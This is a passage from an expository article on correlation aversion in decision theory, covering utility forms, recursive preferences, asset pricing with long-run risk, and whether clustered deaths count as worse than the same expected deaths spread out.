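The experimental evidence for this kind of sensitivity is weak. Zheng and Loewenfeld, in *Salience or event splitting*, attribute much of the earlier evidence to event-splitting, in which people give a prize more weight when the description divides its probability between several events. After controlling for this, they find no consistent effect of correlation. *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) reports an effect in aggregate choices, but it is the opposite of what regret theory predicts and comes from a minority of subjects. Neither result shows whether people mind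 their own losses happening together, because the correlated prizes in these experiments belong to different options, and a subject can choose only one.

### Holding the marginals fixed

A modeller can check whether additive utility leaves something out by listing the coordinates that matter for their own sake, working out their distributions after all saving, rescue, contagion and learning, and then constructing two gambles in which each coordinate has the same final distribution but the coordinates are correlated to different degrees. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) interprets a preference between two such gambles as a preference for one correlation structure over the other, since they differ in nothing else.

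For the two towns, this means removing the effect of the boats. Suppose each town has a 10% chance of flooding, and a flood kills 100 people in a town whether or not the other town floods too. In one gamble the towns always flood together, so there is a 10% chance that 200 people die. In the other they never flood together, so there is a 20% chance that 100 people die. Expected deaths are 20 in both. A planner who is indifferent between the gambles can keep an additive utility function over the towns and put all the effects of correlation into the model of floods and rescue. If the planner still prefers one gamble, improving that model won't explain the preference. The planner then has to add another loss to the list or use a utility function that isn't a sum.

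## What utility functions do respond to correlation?

The expected value of an additively separable utility function depends only on the marginal distributions, so an attitude to correlation must come from the part of the utility function that isn't additively separable, as Meyer notes in *Interdependence in Multivariate Distributions*. For two coordinates, the number D from the proof of the converse measures this part, and its sign shows whether the agent likes or dislikes correlation.

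### Correlation-increasing transformations

Choose a low and a high value for each of two coordinates. A correlation-increasing transformation changes the probabilities of the four combinations as follows, where ε is positive and no larger than the probability of either mixed outcome:

| Change in probability | x2 low | x2 high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 low | +ε | −ε |
| x1 high | −ε | +ε |

The changes in each row and each column add up to zero, so the marginal distributions stay the same. In the coin example, going from opposite sides to independent coins is a transformation with ε = 1/4, and so is going from independent coins to the common coin.

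Multiplying each change in probability by the utility of its outcome gives the change in expected utility:

ε[u(high, high) + u(low, low) − u(high, low) − u(low, high)] = εD.

An agent is correlation-averse if D is negative for every choice of low and high values, correlation-seeking if it is always positive, and correlation-neutral if it is always zero. We can also write D as

[u(high, high) − u(low, high)] − [u(high, low) − u(low, low)].

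D is the gain from raising x1 when x2 is high, minus the same gain when x2 is low. A correlation-averse agent therefore gains less from an improvement in one coordinate when the other is high. If u is smooth, integrating the cross-partial derivative ∂²u/∂x1∂x2 gives D, so a negative cross-partial implies correlation aversion and a positive one implies correlation seeking.

Some agents prefer positive correlation between some outcomes and negative correlation between others. Suppose a patient recovers only after taking at least two doses of a drug over two days. If each day's delivery is either nothing or one dose, the patient wants both deliveries to succeed or fail together, since one dose is useless. If each delivery is either nothing or two doses, the patient wants one to succeed whenever the other fails, since one delivery is enough.

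The sign of D also depends on how we measure the coordinates. It reverses if we replace income with lost income in one coordinate, because "high" then means bad there, but not if we do so in both.

### When is one gamble more correlated than another?

Epstein and Tanny call one gamble more correlated than another if the two have the same marginals and, for every pair of thresholds t1 and t2, the first gives at least as high a probability that x1 ≤ t1 and x2 ≤ t2. Because the marginals are equal, this is equivalent to the first giving at least as high a probability that x1 > t1 and x2 > t2. If there are finitely many outcomes, it is also equivalent to being able to turn the second gamble into the first by a series of correlation-increasing transformations.

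Their main theorem is that a gamble is more correlated in this sense exactly when every correlation-averse agent finds it at least as bad. One direction is immediate, since each transformation in the series lowers a correlation-averse agent's expected utility. For the other direction, consider an agent whose utility is −1 if both coordinates are at or below their thresholds and 0 otherwise. This agent never gains from a correlation-increasing transformation, and its expected utility is minus the probability that both coordinates are low. If all such agents find a gamble at least as bad, that probability must be at least as high for every pair of thresholds. (Epstein and Tanny work with continuous utility functions, which can approximate these as closely as needed.)

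For smooth functions, the result follows from a formula in Gollier (2019), *A general theory of risk apportionment*. The change in expected utility is the integral of the cross-partial derivative times H2 − H1, where H1(x1, x2) and H2(x1, x2) are the probabilities, before and after the change, that both coordinates are at or below those values. If H2 is never below H1 and the cross-partial derivative is never positive, expected utility can't rise. Epstein and Tanny credit Haim Levy and Jacob Paroush with proving the theorem in 1974 under stronger smoothness assumptions.

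The ordering leaves many pairs of gambles unranked, and the correlation coefficient can be misleading about them. Meyer and Strulovici (2012), in *Increasing interdependence of multivariate distributions*, give an example with three levels per coordinate. Suppose the coordinates are health and income, and each can be poor, fair or good. Each gamble gives its four outcomes equal probability:

| | Outcomes (health, income) |
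| --- | --- |
| Gamble A | (poor, fair), (fair, poor), (fair, fair), (good, good) |
| Gamble B | (poor, poor), (fair, fair), (fair, good), (good, fair) |

A and B have the same marginals. If we score poor as 0, fair as 1 and good as 3, A has the higher correlation coefficient. If we score good as 1.5 instead, B does. Merging categories makes the reversal larger. If a survey records only "good" and "not good", the coefficient is 1 for A and −1/3 for B. If it records only "poor" and "not poor", the coefficient is −1/3 for A and 1 for B.

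Correlation-averse agents disagree about this pair too. Someone who only wants to avoid being poor in both coordinates prefers A, where that never happens, to B, where it happens a quarter of the time. Someone who only wants at least one coordinate to be good prefers B, where that happens half the time, to A, where it happens a quarter of the time.

A more correlated gamble always has a higher covariance (the correlation coefficient before dividing by the two standard deviations). But Epstein and Tanny show that a higher covariance is guaranteed to make a correlation-averse agent worse off only if utility has the form a(x1) + b(x2) + αx1x2. With this form and fixed marginals, expected utility can change only through the expected product of x1 and x2, which changes by the same amount as the covariance and is multiplied by α. The correlation coefficient is also enough to rank gambles when it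 and the marginals together determine the joint distribution, as they do if each coordinate takes only two values or if the coordinates are jointly normal.

### A curved function of a sum

One way to get a non-zero D is to add the coordinates' values and then apply a curved function, so that u(x) = φ(v1(x1) + v2(x2)) with φ increasing. If φ is concave, the agent is correlation-averse. For √(x1 + x2), expected utility in the coin example is 0.71 with the common coin, 0.85 with independent coins and 1 with opposite sides. Squaring the total instead reverses the order, with values of 2, 1.5 and 1.

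As with the investor's two shares, correlation makes the total more variable without changing its average. *Some consequences of correlation aversion in decision science* (Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Rey, 2010) uses this link to treat risk aversion, along with several finer attitudes to risk, as consequences of correlation aversion.

Since φ doesn't affect the ranking of sure outcomes, two agents can rank them all the same way and still have opposite attitudes to correlation. This is true even when the original utility function isn't additive. The health-and-wealth agent with utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0 has a D of 2 and prefers the common coin. Taking square roots gives 2.24, 1.41, 1 and 0. The four outcomes keep the same order, but D falls to −0.18, so the agent now prefers opposite sides to the common coin.

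In general, applying φ to a smooth utility function u changes its cross-partial derivative from u12 to φ′ × u12 + φ″ × u1 × u2, where u1 and u2 are the marginal utilities of the two coordinates. If the agent prefers more of each coordinate, a concave φ, which increases risk aversion, makes the last term negative. So greater risk aversion can make a correlation-seeking agent correlation-averse, but not the reverse.

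The curvature of φ also affects how the agent treats risk in one coordinate alone. Under Abbas's "chain rule" for a function of a sum, risk aversion in x1 equals the risk aversion of φ times the slope of v1, plus the risk aversion of v1 itself. An analyst can therefore work out someone's attitude to correlation from how they rank sure outcomes and how they gamble on one coordinate. Suppose someone ranks sure outcomes by √x1 + √x2 and faces gambles on x1 with x2 fixed at zero. If they judge these gambles by the expected value of √x1, then φ is linear and they are correlation-neutral. If they are risk-neutral, then φ(s) = s² and they are correlation-seeking.

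### Adding a product term

Keeney and Raiffa's textbook uses another form for two coordinates:

u(x1, x2) = k1u1(x1) + k2u2(x2) + k3u1(x1)u2(x2).

Here u, u1 and u2 all run from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, so k1 + k2 + k3 = 1. The cross-partial derivative is k3 times the product of the slopes of u1 and u2, so if more of each coordinate is better, the sign of k3 determines the agent's attitude to correlation. A negative k3 means the coordinates are partial substitutes, and a positive k3 means each is worth more when the other is good.

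This form follows from mutual utility independence, which means that each coordinate is utility independent of the other. To derive the form:

1. Fix x2. Since preferences among gambles on x1 don't depend on x2, utility must be A + B × u1(x1), where A and B may depend on x2 and B is positive.
2. Setting x1 to its worst level makes u1 zero, so A is the utility of the worst x1 with this x2. Write this as k2u2(x2).
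3. Setting x1 to its best level gives A + B. Since preferences among gambles on x2 don't depend on x1 either, this is a linear function of u2(x2). It runs from k1, when x2 is worst, to 1, when x2 is best, so it equals k1 + (1 − k1)u2(x2).
4. Subtracting gives B = k1 + (1 − k1 − k2)u2(x2). Substituting A and B into A + B × u1(x1) gives the formula, with k3 = 1 − k1 − k2.

In Abbas's example of salary and vacation, suppose a person assigns a utility of 0.7 to the best salary with no vacation and 0.6 to the best vacation with no salary. Then k3 is −0.3. A 50-50 gamble between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 0.5, while a 50-50 gamble between the two mixed outcomes has an expected utility of 0.65.

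Changing k3 while keeping u1 and u2 fixed doesn't change the person's attitude to gambles on each coordinate, but it generally changes the trade-offs between sure outcomes. If utility is a function of a sum, the analyst can instead keep those trade-offs fixed and let the attitude to single-coordinate risk change.

### Multiplicative utility

Multiplicative utility extends the product form to any number of coordinates. We can write it as

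u(x) = (1 − exp(−a(v1(x1) + ... + vn(xn))))/a.

The agent is correlation-averse if *a* is positive and correlation-seeking if *a* is negative. As *a* approaches zero, the function approaches the plain sum. Richard singled out the case where *a* is positive, the "negative multiplicative" form, in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*.

For the coin example, with each vi(xi) equal to xi, the table gives the sure total that the agent would find just as good as each arrangement:

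| | Common coin | Independent coins | Opposite sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = −1 | 1.43 | 1.24 | 1 |
| a = 0 (a plain sum) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1 |
| a = 10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1 |

All four agents rank sure outcomes by x1 + x2. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. So when the coordinates are independent, an agent with multiplicative utility can value each one separately and add the results. With a = 1, one coin is worth 0.38 and two independent coins are worth 0.76.

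Decision analysts usually write multiplicative utility in terms of scaled functions:

1 + ku(x) = (1 + kk1u1(x1)) × ... × (1 + kknun(xn)).

A negative k corresponds to a positive a. Multiplying this out for two coordinates gives the product form again, with product coefficient k3 = k × k1 × k2, so the two forms are the same function.

*Cross Risk Apportionment and Non-financial Correlated Background Uncertainty* (Asano and Osaki, 2023) uses another example from this family. An agent's wealth w and health h combine into an index w^ψ × h^(1−ψ), and utility is the index to the power 1 − γ, divided by 1 − γ. The logarithm of the index is a sum, and a equals γ − 1. The weight ψ determines all choices between sure outcomes, and γ determines the attitude to correlation. The agent is correlation-seeking when γ is below 1 and correlation-averse when it is above 1. At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm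 of the index, and the agent is neutral.

The exponential is special because it satisfies mutual utility independence, which means that preferences among gambles on any group of coordinates don't depend on the fixed levels of the rest. If utility is φ of a sum, changing a fixed coordinate shifts the sum by a constant, and this shift must leave preferences among gambles on the other coordinates unchanged. Only a linear or an exponential φ has this property. A square root doesn't, because someone with utility √(x1 + x2) is much more averse to a gamble on x1 when x2 is 0 than when it is 100.

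So an agent with mutual utility independence has either additive or multiplicative utility. An analyst can establish mutual utility independence without testing every group of coordinates. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) gives sufficient conditions for n coordinates, where n is at least three. The analyst picks one coordinate and checks that preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the levels of the others, then checks that trade-offs between it and each other coordinate don't depend on the remaining ones. This takes n checks in total. Keeney's earlier paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions* applied the method to the development of Mexico City's airport, with six attributes.

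Overlapping groups of attributes also reduce the number of independence conditions to check. Suppose preferences among gambles on health and income don't depend on leisure, and preferences among gambles on income and leisure don't depend on health. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, proves that preferences among gambles on income alone, health alone, leisure alone, or health and leisure together then don't depend on the remaining attributes either.

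Multiplicative utility is restrictive in two ways. First, a single number a governs every pair of coordinates, so an agent who prefers more of each coordinate can't be correlation-averse about health and income but correlation-seeking about income and leisure. Second, utility can't be unbounded in both directions, because it stays below 1/a if a is positive and above 1/a if a is negative. Fishburn and Keeney's paper *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves that if utility is unbounded above and below, either it is additive or preferences over some coordinate reverse. This is because, in the product form, the value of improving x1 is proportional to k1 + k3u2(x2). If k3 is negative and u2 could grow without limit, this value would eventually become negative, and the agent would want x1 to get worse.

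Mutual utility independence is also a substantive assumption, since it is debatable whether coordinates that a choice doesn't affect should influence that choice. For choices over time, economists often use recursive utility instead, which recalculates the value of the future in each period.

### More than two coordinates

When outcomes have many coordinates, an agent is correlation-averse if D is negative for every pair of coordinates, whatever the fixed levels of the others. Meyer and Strulovici (2013), in *Beyond Correlation*, extend the theorem about transformations to this case. Gamble A is worse than gamble B for every correlation-averse agent exactly when a series of correlation-increasing transformations turns B into A. Each transformation involves two coordinates and leaves the rest fixed. They also give a linear programme that checks whether such a series exists.

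The simple test with thresholds fails. Suppose a city has four power stations, each of which fails half the time. In one arrangement the number of failures is always odd, and in the other it is always even. Each arrangement has eight possible combinations of failures, all equally likely. Any three stations are independent of each other in both arrangements, so the marginals and correlation coefficients are the same.

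| | Odd number of failures | Even number of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that none fail | 0 | 1/8 |
| Probability that all fail | 0 | 1/8 |
| Expected failures beyond the second | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The even arrangement makes both extremes more likely and passes the threshold test for being more correlated. A city that loses power only when all four stations fail prefers the odd arrangement. But a city that can cope with two failures, and bears a fixed cost for each further one, prefers the even arrangement. Neither city ever gains from a correlation-increasing transformation, so the arrangements can't be ranked. Meyer and Strulovici use the same pattern of probabilities to show that the threshold test isn't sufficient for four coordinates.

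Perfect correlation also has no natural opposite when there are more than two coordinates. Two coins can be linked so that they always land on opposite sides, but with three coins at least two must match. Meyer and Strulovici compare five definitions of "more correlated" that are equivalent for two coordinates. For three coordinates only two of the five are equivalent, and for four or more all five differ.

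A change satisfies one of these definitions if every agent whose utility is a concave function of a sum dislikes it. With two coordinates, every correlation-averse agent then dislikes the change, but with three coordinates of three levels each, some may not. Testing only utility functions of this kind can therefore miss disagreements among correlation-averse agents.

If each coordinate is either good or bad and the agent treats them all alike, utility depends only on the number of good coordinates, and the agent is correlation-averse exactly when utility is a concave function of that number. For example, Keeney supposes that one policy kills half the fish in a stream, while another has an even chance of killing all of them or none. The expected loss is the same, but Keeney thinks most people would prefer the sure loss of half. If every fish is equally likely to be in the half that dies, each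 has a 50% chance of dying under both policies, so the preference is a case of correlation aversion.

### More correlation can increase risky investment

A correlation-averse agent is worse off when correlation increases, but doesn't always respond by taking less risk. Asano and Osaki study an investor who divides money between a safe and a risky asset and also faces a health risk they can't control. If good returns start to coincide with good health, a correlation-averse investor won't necessarily move money into the safe asset, even though its return doesn't vary with health.

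The opposite can also happen. Suppose the investor's utility is −exp(−w) in good health and −2exp(−w) in bad health, where w is the gain from investing. This investor is correlation-averse, since money is worth more in bad health. Each unit of the risky asset loses 1 with probability 10% and gains 1 or 3 with probability 45% each. When the asset loses money, good and bad health are equally likely.

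- If the gain of 1 comes with good health and the gain of 3 with bad health, the best investment is 0.90 units, and expected utility is −0.61.
- If the gain of 1 comes with bad health and the gain of 3 with good health, the best investment is 0.99 units, and expected utility is −0.76.

The change is a correlation-increasing transformation, and it makes the investor worse off. Bad health now comes with the smaller gain, so the investor has less money when they need it more. But the asset still makes a profit in that case, and buying more of it would increase the money they have.

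Asano and Osaki show that investment falls if a measure they call "partial cross prudence" is at most 1. The measure compares the size of the investor's gain with how quickly health's effect on the value of an extra dollar fades as wealth grows. For this utility function, it equals the gain, which is about 2.7 when the investor holds 0.90 units and each gains 3. If the change had instead paired bad health with the asset's loss and good health with one of its gains, any correlation-averse investor would have had a reason to invest less.

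## Does it matter whether good and bad periods come together?

Economists usually value a stream of consumption c0, c1, ..., cT by its discounted expected utility:

E[u(c0) + βu(c1) + ... + β^T u(cT)].

Here u is the utility of one period's consumption, and β is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that gives later periods less weight. This is additive utility with dates as the coordinates, so correlation between dates doesn't affect it.

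Suppose consumption in each of ten periods is either 1 or 0. In one gamble, a single coin toss settles all ten periods. In the other, each period has its own toss. Total consumption averages 5 in both, but its variance is 25 with one toss and 2.5 with ten. The chance of consuming nothing across all ten periods is one half with one toss and 1 in 1,024 with ten. As with the worker's two pay schemes, discounted expected utility assigns both gambles the same value. Sargent and Stachurski point out that Paul Samuelson, who did much to popularise this model, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that the model holds.

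### One curve for risk and time

The curvature of u determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Suppose someone has an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 this year. They would find a sure income of c just as good if u(c) = ½u(50,000) + ½u(100,000). Now suppose they will certainly have $50,000 this year and $100,000 next year, and they don't discount next year. They would find a steady income of c just as good if 2u(c) = u(50,000) + u(100,000), which is the same equation multiplied by 2.

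A common choice is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With γ = 2, the answer to both questions is $66,667. With γ = 10, it is about $54,000, so this person would give up $42,000 of a guaranteed $150,000 to spread the rest evenly over two years. If their consumption were growing by 2% a year, they would want to borrow at any interest rate below about 22%.

The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how readily someone shifts consumption between dates when interest rates change. For this function, it equals 1/γ. Andersen and colleagues attribute this inverse relationship between the elasticity and risk aversion to additive separability.

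We can also write discounted expected utility as V_t = u(c_t) + βE[V_{t+1}], where V_t is the value at date t of consumption from then on. Future utility enters only through its expected value, so the person is risk-neutral about it, as Sargent and Stachurski observe. Persistent shocks make future utility more variable, but this matters to someone only if their preferences have curvature beyond that of u. Economists have added this curvature either to lifetime utility or to future utility at each date.

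### A concave function of lifetime utility

One approach, which builds on *Risk aversion with many commodities* (Kihlstrom and Mirman, 1974), stays within expected utility. The person maximises the expected value of φ(L), where L is the discounted sum of utilities over a lifetime and φ is increasing and concave. With φ(L) = √L and no discounting, a single coin toss that decides all ten periods is as good as 2.5 good periods for certain, while a separate toss for each period is as good as 4.9. Since φ doesn't change the ranking of sure streams, u still determines how readily the person shifts consumption between dates.

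*Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices* (Van den Heuvel, 2008) uses power functions and chooses φ so that φ(u(c)) is proportional to c^(1−α)/(1−α). The elasticity of intertemporal substitution is still 1/γ, but α measures aversion to gambles that raise or lower consumption by the same percentage in every period of life. The person is averse to correlation between consumption at different dates when α is greater than γ.

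Relative risk aversion for a gamble on a single period's consumption lies between γ and α. If consumption is constant over n periods and there is no discounting, it equals γ + (α − γ)/n. With γ = 2, α = 10 and ten periods, that is 2.8. Bommier (2007), in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*, shows that the gap between relative risk aversion and the inverse of the elasticity has a simple relationship to correlation aversion. Here the gap is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, and it would disappear if α equalled γ and utility were additive.

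A drawback is that past consumption affects present choices. Take φ(L) = √L and u(c) = c, and consider someone in the last of ten periods who can have 0.4 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 1. They prefer the certain 0.4 if they had nothing in the first nine periods, but the gamble if they had 1 in each. Kihlstrom has studied consumers who ignore past consumption, but Van den Heuvel notes that such consumers make plans they later want to change.

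With an exponential φ, which gives multiplicative utility, past consumption doesn't affect how a person ranks future outcomes. But if the person discounts, their correlation aversion falls with age. After t periods, the parameter *a* in multiplicative utility becomes aβ^t when applied to the utility still to come. With β = 0.97 a year, it halves in about 23 years.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin also objected that, with discounting and no growth, the distant past affects the value of present consumption more than the recent past does. Van den Heuvel replies that this doesn't happen when future utility outweighs past utility, as it can if consumption is growing and the elasticity of substitution is above one. In that case, with independent growth rates and a long horizon, the extra return that investors demand on shares depends only on α. The safe interest rate depends mainly on γ and β. Like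 any expected-utility maximiser, these investors don't care when they learn about future consumption, unless the information helps them make decisions.

### Recursive utility

The other approach applies a curve to future utility at each date:

V_t = u(c_t) + βf^(−1)(E[f(V_{t+1})]).

As before, V_t is the value at date t of present and future consumption, u is the utility of one period's consumption and β is the discount factor. The expectation E is conditional on what the person knows at date t. The increasing function f, with inverse f^(−1), describes their attitude to risk about future utility, so f^(−1)(E[f(V_{t+1})]) is the sure level of future utility they would find as good as the uncertain one. At the last date, V_T = u(c_T). If f is linear, the formula reduces to discounted expected utility.

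David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced this class of preferences in 1978. Epstein and Zin popularised a special case in 1989, in which u and f are both power functions and f(u(c)) is proportional to c^(1−α)/(1−α). Relative risk aversion is α and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/γ, so economists can set the two separately. Past consumption does not affect preferences over future consumption, and people carry out their plans.

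But these people generally care about when they learn their future, even if they can't act on the information. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) ask readers to imagine that a coin toss at either date 1 or date 2 will set their consumption from date 2 onwards. Under discounted expected utility, the timing of the toss makes no difference. People with Epstein-Zin preferences prefer the earlier toss exactly when α is greater than γ.

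For example, let f(x) = √x, u(c) = c and β = 1. Suppose consumption is 1 at date 1 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 at date 2.

- If the toss is at date 1, V_1 is either 1 or 2. From date 0, this is as good as a sure (½√1 + ½√2)², or 1.46.
- If the toss is at date 2, the gamble is worth (½√0 + ½√1)², or 0.25, at date 1. Adding consumption at date 1 gives 1.25.

With the early toss, the person adds the sure 1 to both possible results before applying the square root. Someone with square-root utility is less averse to a given gamble when the amounts are larger, so the same risk does less harm.

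### Hedging against information

If a single coin toss determines consumption in every period, good periods can't offset bad ones, but the toss reveals all future consumption at the start. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) studies this trade-off. The table gives values for two risky periods in which consumption is 0 or 1, again with f(x) = √x, u(c) = c and β = 1.

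| Arrangement | Value from date 0 |
| --- | --- |
| Independent coins, one toss each period | 0.65 |
| Independent coins, both tosses in period 1 | 0.73 |
| Common coin, toss in period 1 | 0.50 |
| Opposite sides of one coin, toss in period 1 | 1.00 |

Moving from one toss each period to a common coin adds 0.07 because the person learns everything in period 1, but takes away 0.23 because one period can no longer make up for the other, so the person is worse off overall. The common coin and opposite sides reveal the same amount of information, so comparing them isolates the hedging motive. Stanca shows that people with recursive utility always prefer opposite sides, or are indifferent, exactly when f is concave.

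Even when f is concave, a common coin can be better than independent coins, because the value of information can outweigh the loss of hedging. Let f(x) = log(x − 1), keep u(c) = c and β = 1, and suppose consumption in each period is 1.01 or 2. A common coin is worth 2.75, while independent coins with one toss each period are worth 2.53. A person with these preferences is extremely averse to risk when future utility is close to 1, as it may be when only one period is left. The common coin settles the second period's consumption earlier, when two periods of utility are still to come and their total is further from 1.

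Stanca's main theorem identifies when hedging wins. It applies to functions f for which the person likes early information whatever u and β are. (It also assumes that f has three continuous derivatives, and that u takes all positive values.) Every recursive preference with such an f is correlation-averse if and only if

- f is concave, and
- the relative risk aversion of f, −xf″(x)/f′(x), never falls as x rises.

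Correlation aversion has a slightly narrower meaning here than in the static case. Stanca starts from independent draws with the same distribution in each period, then makes it more likely that the second period repeats the first. A correlation-averse person never gains from this change.

The condition that relative risk aversion doesn't fall as utility rises limits how much the person values information. The person likes early resolution because their absolute risk aversion, −f″(x)/f′(x), falls as utility rises, and under this condition it can fall no faster than in proportion to 1/x. The function log(x − 1) breaks the condition because its relative risk aversion is x/(x − 1), which falls as x rises. The power functions in Epstein-Zin preferences satisfy it because their relative risk aversion is constant.

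Among the functions covered by the theorem, only an affine function f(x) = A + Bx with B > 0 gives correlation-neutral preferences. The recursion is then V_t = u(c_t) + βE[V_{t+1}], so departing from expected utility in this way produces no new correlation-neutral preferences.

With an exponential f and β = 1, recursive utility gives the same ranking as multiplicative utility. The person is indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved but still averse to correlation. If β is below 1, they prefer uncertainty to be resolved early.

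Stanca also connects correlation aversion to doubts about probabilities. If the relative risk aversion of f is constant, or rises at a rate that never slows, the person values the future as if the stated probabilities might be wrong. For each alternative distribution of future utility, they calculate the expected value and add a penalty for that distribution's distance from the stated one. They then use the lowest total. On this interpretation, a persistent bad state lowers the person's valuation partly because it might be more likely than the stated probabilities imply.

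### The persistence premium

Stanca measures the strength of correlation aversion by the fraction of consumption someone would give up to make the periods independent. In the square-root example, the common coin is worth 0.50 and separate tosses are worth 0.65, so the person would give up 24% of consumption in both risky periods. If the second period repeats the first with probability 75% instead of 100%, the person would give up 14%. At 50%, the person would give up nothing because the periods are already independent.

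The premium rises with persistence, but more slowly at higher levels of persistence, in line with Stanca's general approximation. Greater risk aversion makes the premium rise faster, while a stronger preference for early information increases the slowdown.

### Long-run risk in asset pricing

Shares have earned much higher average returns than safe bonds, and discounted expected utility can explain the gap only with very high risk aversion. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's 2004 model of long-run risk explains the gap by combining Epstein-Zin preferences with small, persistent changes in consumption growth. In their monthly model, a typical ordinary shock changes the level of consumption by 0.78%. A typical shock to the persistent part of growth changes next month's consumption by only 0.03%, but its effect on growth fades so slowly that consumption eventually changes by about 1.6%. Shares do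 badly when long-run prospects worsen, so correlation-averse investors demand a higher return to hold them.

Stanca calculates that the investor would give up 30% of their wealth to remove this persistence if they had relative risk aversion of 7.5 and an elasticity of substitution of one, and 39% if their risk aversion were 10. These premiums seem far too high for such a small component of monthly growth. Stanca finds that risk aversion of only about 1 fits a laboratory measurement of correlation aversion, and at that level the persistence premium in the same model is below 1%.

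Removing persistence also slightly reduces the variance of monthly growth, but Stanca shows that correcting for this leaves the premium at 30% when risk aversion is 7.5. A larger complication is that growth rates accumulate, so persistent growth makes the level of consumption at each later date more variable. In this model, the standard deviation of log consumption ten years ahead is about 15% with persistence and 9% without it. The marginal distributions of consumption therefore differ, and someone with discounted expected utility and γ = 7.5 would also pay to remove the persistence. So we can't attribute the whole 30% to a dislike of correlation between levels of consumption at different dates.

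Epstein and colleagues had earlier found a related problem with these preferences. They calculated what share of present and future consumption the investor would give up to learn next month what all future consumption will be, without being able to act on it. With an elasticity of 1.5 and constant volatility, the share is 23% for risk aversion of 7.5 and 29% for risk aversion of 10. With independent growth rates, it is around 7 to 10%. Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz (2014), in *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty*, report that a later calibration of the long-run risk model implies 85%.

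### Separating correlation aversion from a taste for early information

With Epstein-Zin preferences, raising risk aversion also strengthens the desire for early information, which partly offsets the dislike of persistence. Stanca argues that this is why the model needs such high risk aversion to produce enough correlation aversion to match share returns. The proposed remedy is a more flexible function:

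f(x) = ((1 − k)/k) × (x/(1 − k) + b)^k, with k below 1 and not zero, and b at least zero.

Setting b to zero gives Epstein-Zin preferences. If b is positive and k becomes very negative, f approaches an exponential. A person with β close to 1 can then be strongly averse to correlation while caring very little about timing.

Stanca compares k = −2 and b = 0.72 with standard Epstein-Zin parameters. The relative risk aversion of f, which applies to utility instead of consumption, drops from 28 to just over 2, and the preference for early information drops to about a fifteenth. Stanca reports that both versions value a common coin 3.4% less than independent coins when consumption in each of two periods is 5 or 10. But the formula gives only 1.6% for the new parameters, so some of the reduction in risk aversion comes with weaker correlation aversion. The comparison also uses these simple gambles,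 so it doesn't show that the new function can match returns on shares and bonds.

Andries and colleagues instead model people as less averse to distant risks than to immediate ones. Learning everything next month turns distant risks into immediate ones, which makes early resolution less attractive. Their model can match the extra return on shares even though its investors would pay almost nothing for early information. But these investors are dynamically inconsistent, meaning they may choose a future mix of risky assets and then want a different one when the time comes.

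Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, note that standard models can't combine three properties across all possible choices: consistent plans, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to when uncertainty is resolved. They examine a model by Selden and Stux that doesn't guarantee consistent plans. The model replaces uncertain consumption at each future date with the sure amount the person would find just as good, then adds up the discounted utilities of these amounts.

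Each sure amount depends only on the marginal distribution for its date, so someone with these preferences is neutral to correlation, even though their attitudes to risk and time are separate. Separating risk aversion from the elasticity of substitution is therefore not enough to make a model sensitive to correlation.

Kubler and colleagues find a class of investment problems in which people with these preferences do keep to their plans. They assume power functions for both attitudes, and that past events don't affect the sure return an investor would find just as good as their portfolio's return. The second assumption holds, for example, when returns are independent and have the same distribution each period. In these problems, Selden and Stux's model predicts exactly the same saving and investment as Epstein-Zin preferences, so an economist who observed only those choices couldn't tell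 whether the investor was averse to correlation.

### Persistence across generations

In another application, Stanca treats each generation of a family as a date. Parents care about their descendants through Epstein-Zin preferences, and children inherit some of their parents' human capital (the skills and education that raise earnings). The government chooses how progressive to make income tax. At 0% progressivity the tax redistributes nothing, and at 100% everyone has the same income after tax.

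| Best rate of progressivity | No persistence in ability | Persistence of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted expected utility with log utility | 33% | 35% |
| Recursive utility with relative risk aversion of 10 | 45% | 52% |

More redistribution weakens the link between parents' and children's incomes. People with recursive utility value this mobility even though it makes their descendants' incomes harder to predict.

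The table mixes correlation aversion with other effects. The people in the lower row are much more risk-averse, which helps explain why their best rate is already 12 points higher when ability doesn't persist. Raising persistence to 0.6 also increases the long-run variance of log ability by 56%, because the size of each generation's new shock stays fixed in the model. Isolating the effect of correlation would require shrinking those shocks so that the spread of ability within each generation stayed the same.

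## Are many deaths at once worse than the same expected deaths spread out?

Let each coordinate xi represent a person, with xi equal to 1 if person i dies and 0 if they survive. Since each coordinate has only two values, a planner with additive utility attaches a fixed loss to each person's death and adds up the losses. If the planner treats everyone alike, these losses are equal, and maximising expected utility means minimising expected deaths.

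Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of dying. Their risks might be independent, they might come from a single danger that kills everyone or no one, or they might come from a random draw that kills exactly one person.

| | Independent risks | One common risk | One random victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody dies | 36.6% | 99% | 0% |
| Exactly one person dies | 37.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two or more people die | 26.4% | 1% (all 100) | 0% |
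| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The planner is indifferent between the three. The same is true for any N people who each have a 1/N chance of dying, because expected deaths are N × 1/N = 1 however the risks are related. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, point out that standard cost-benefit analysis is also indifferent to how deaths are spread, since it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money.

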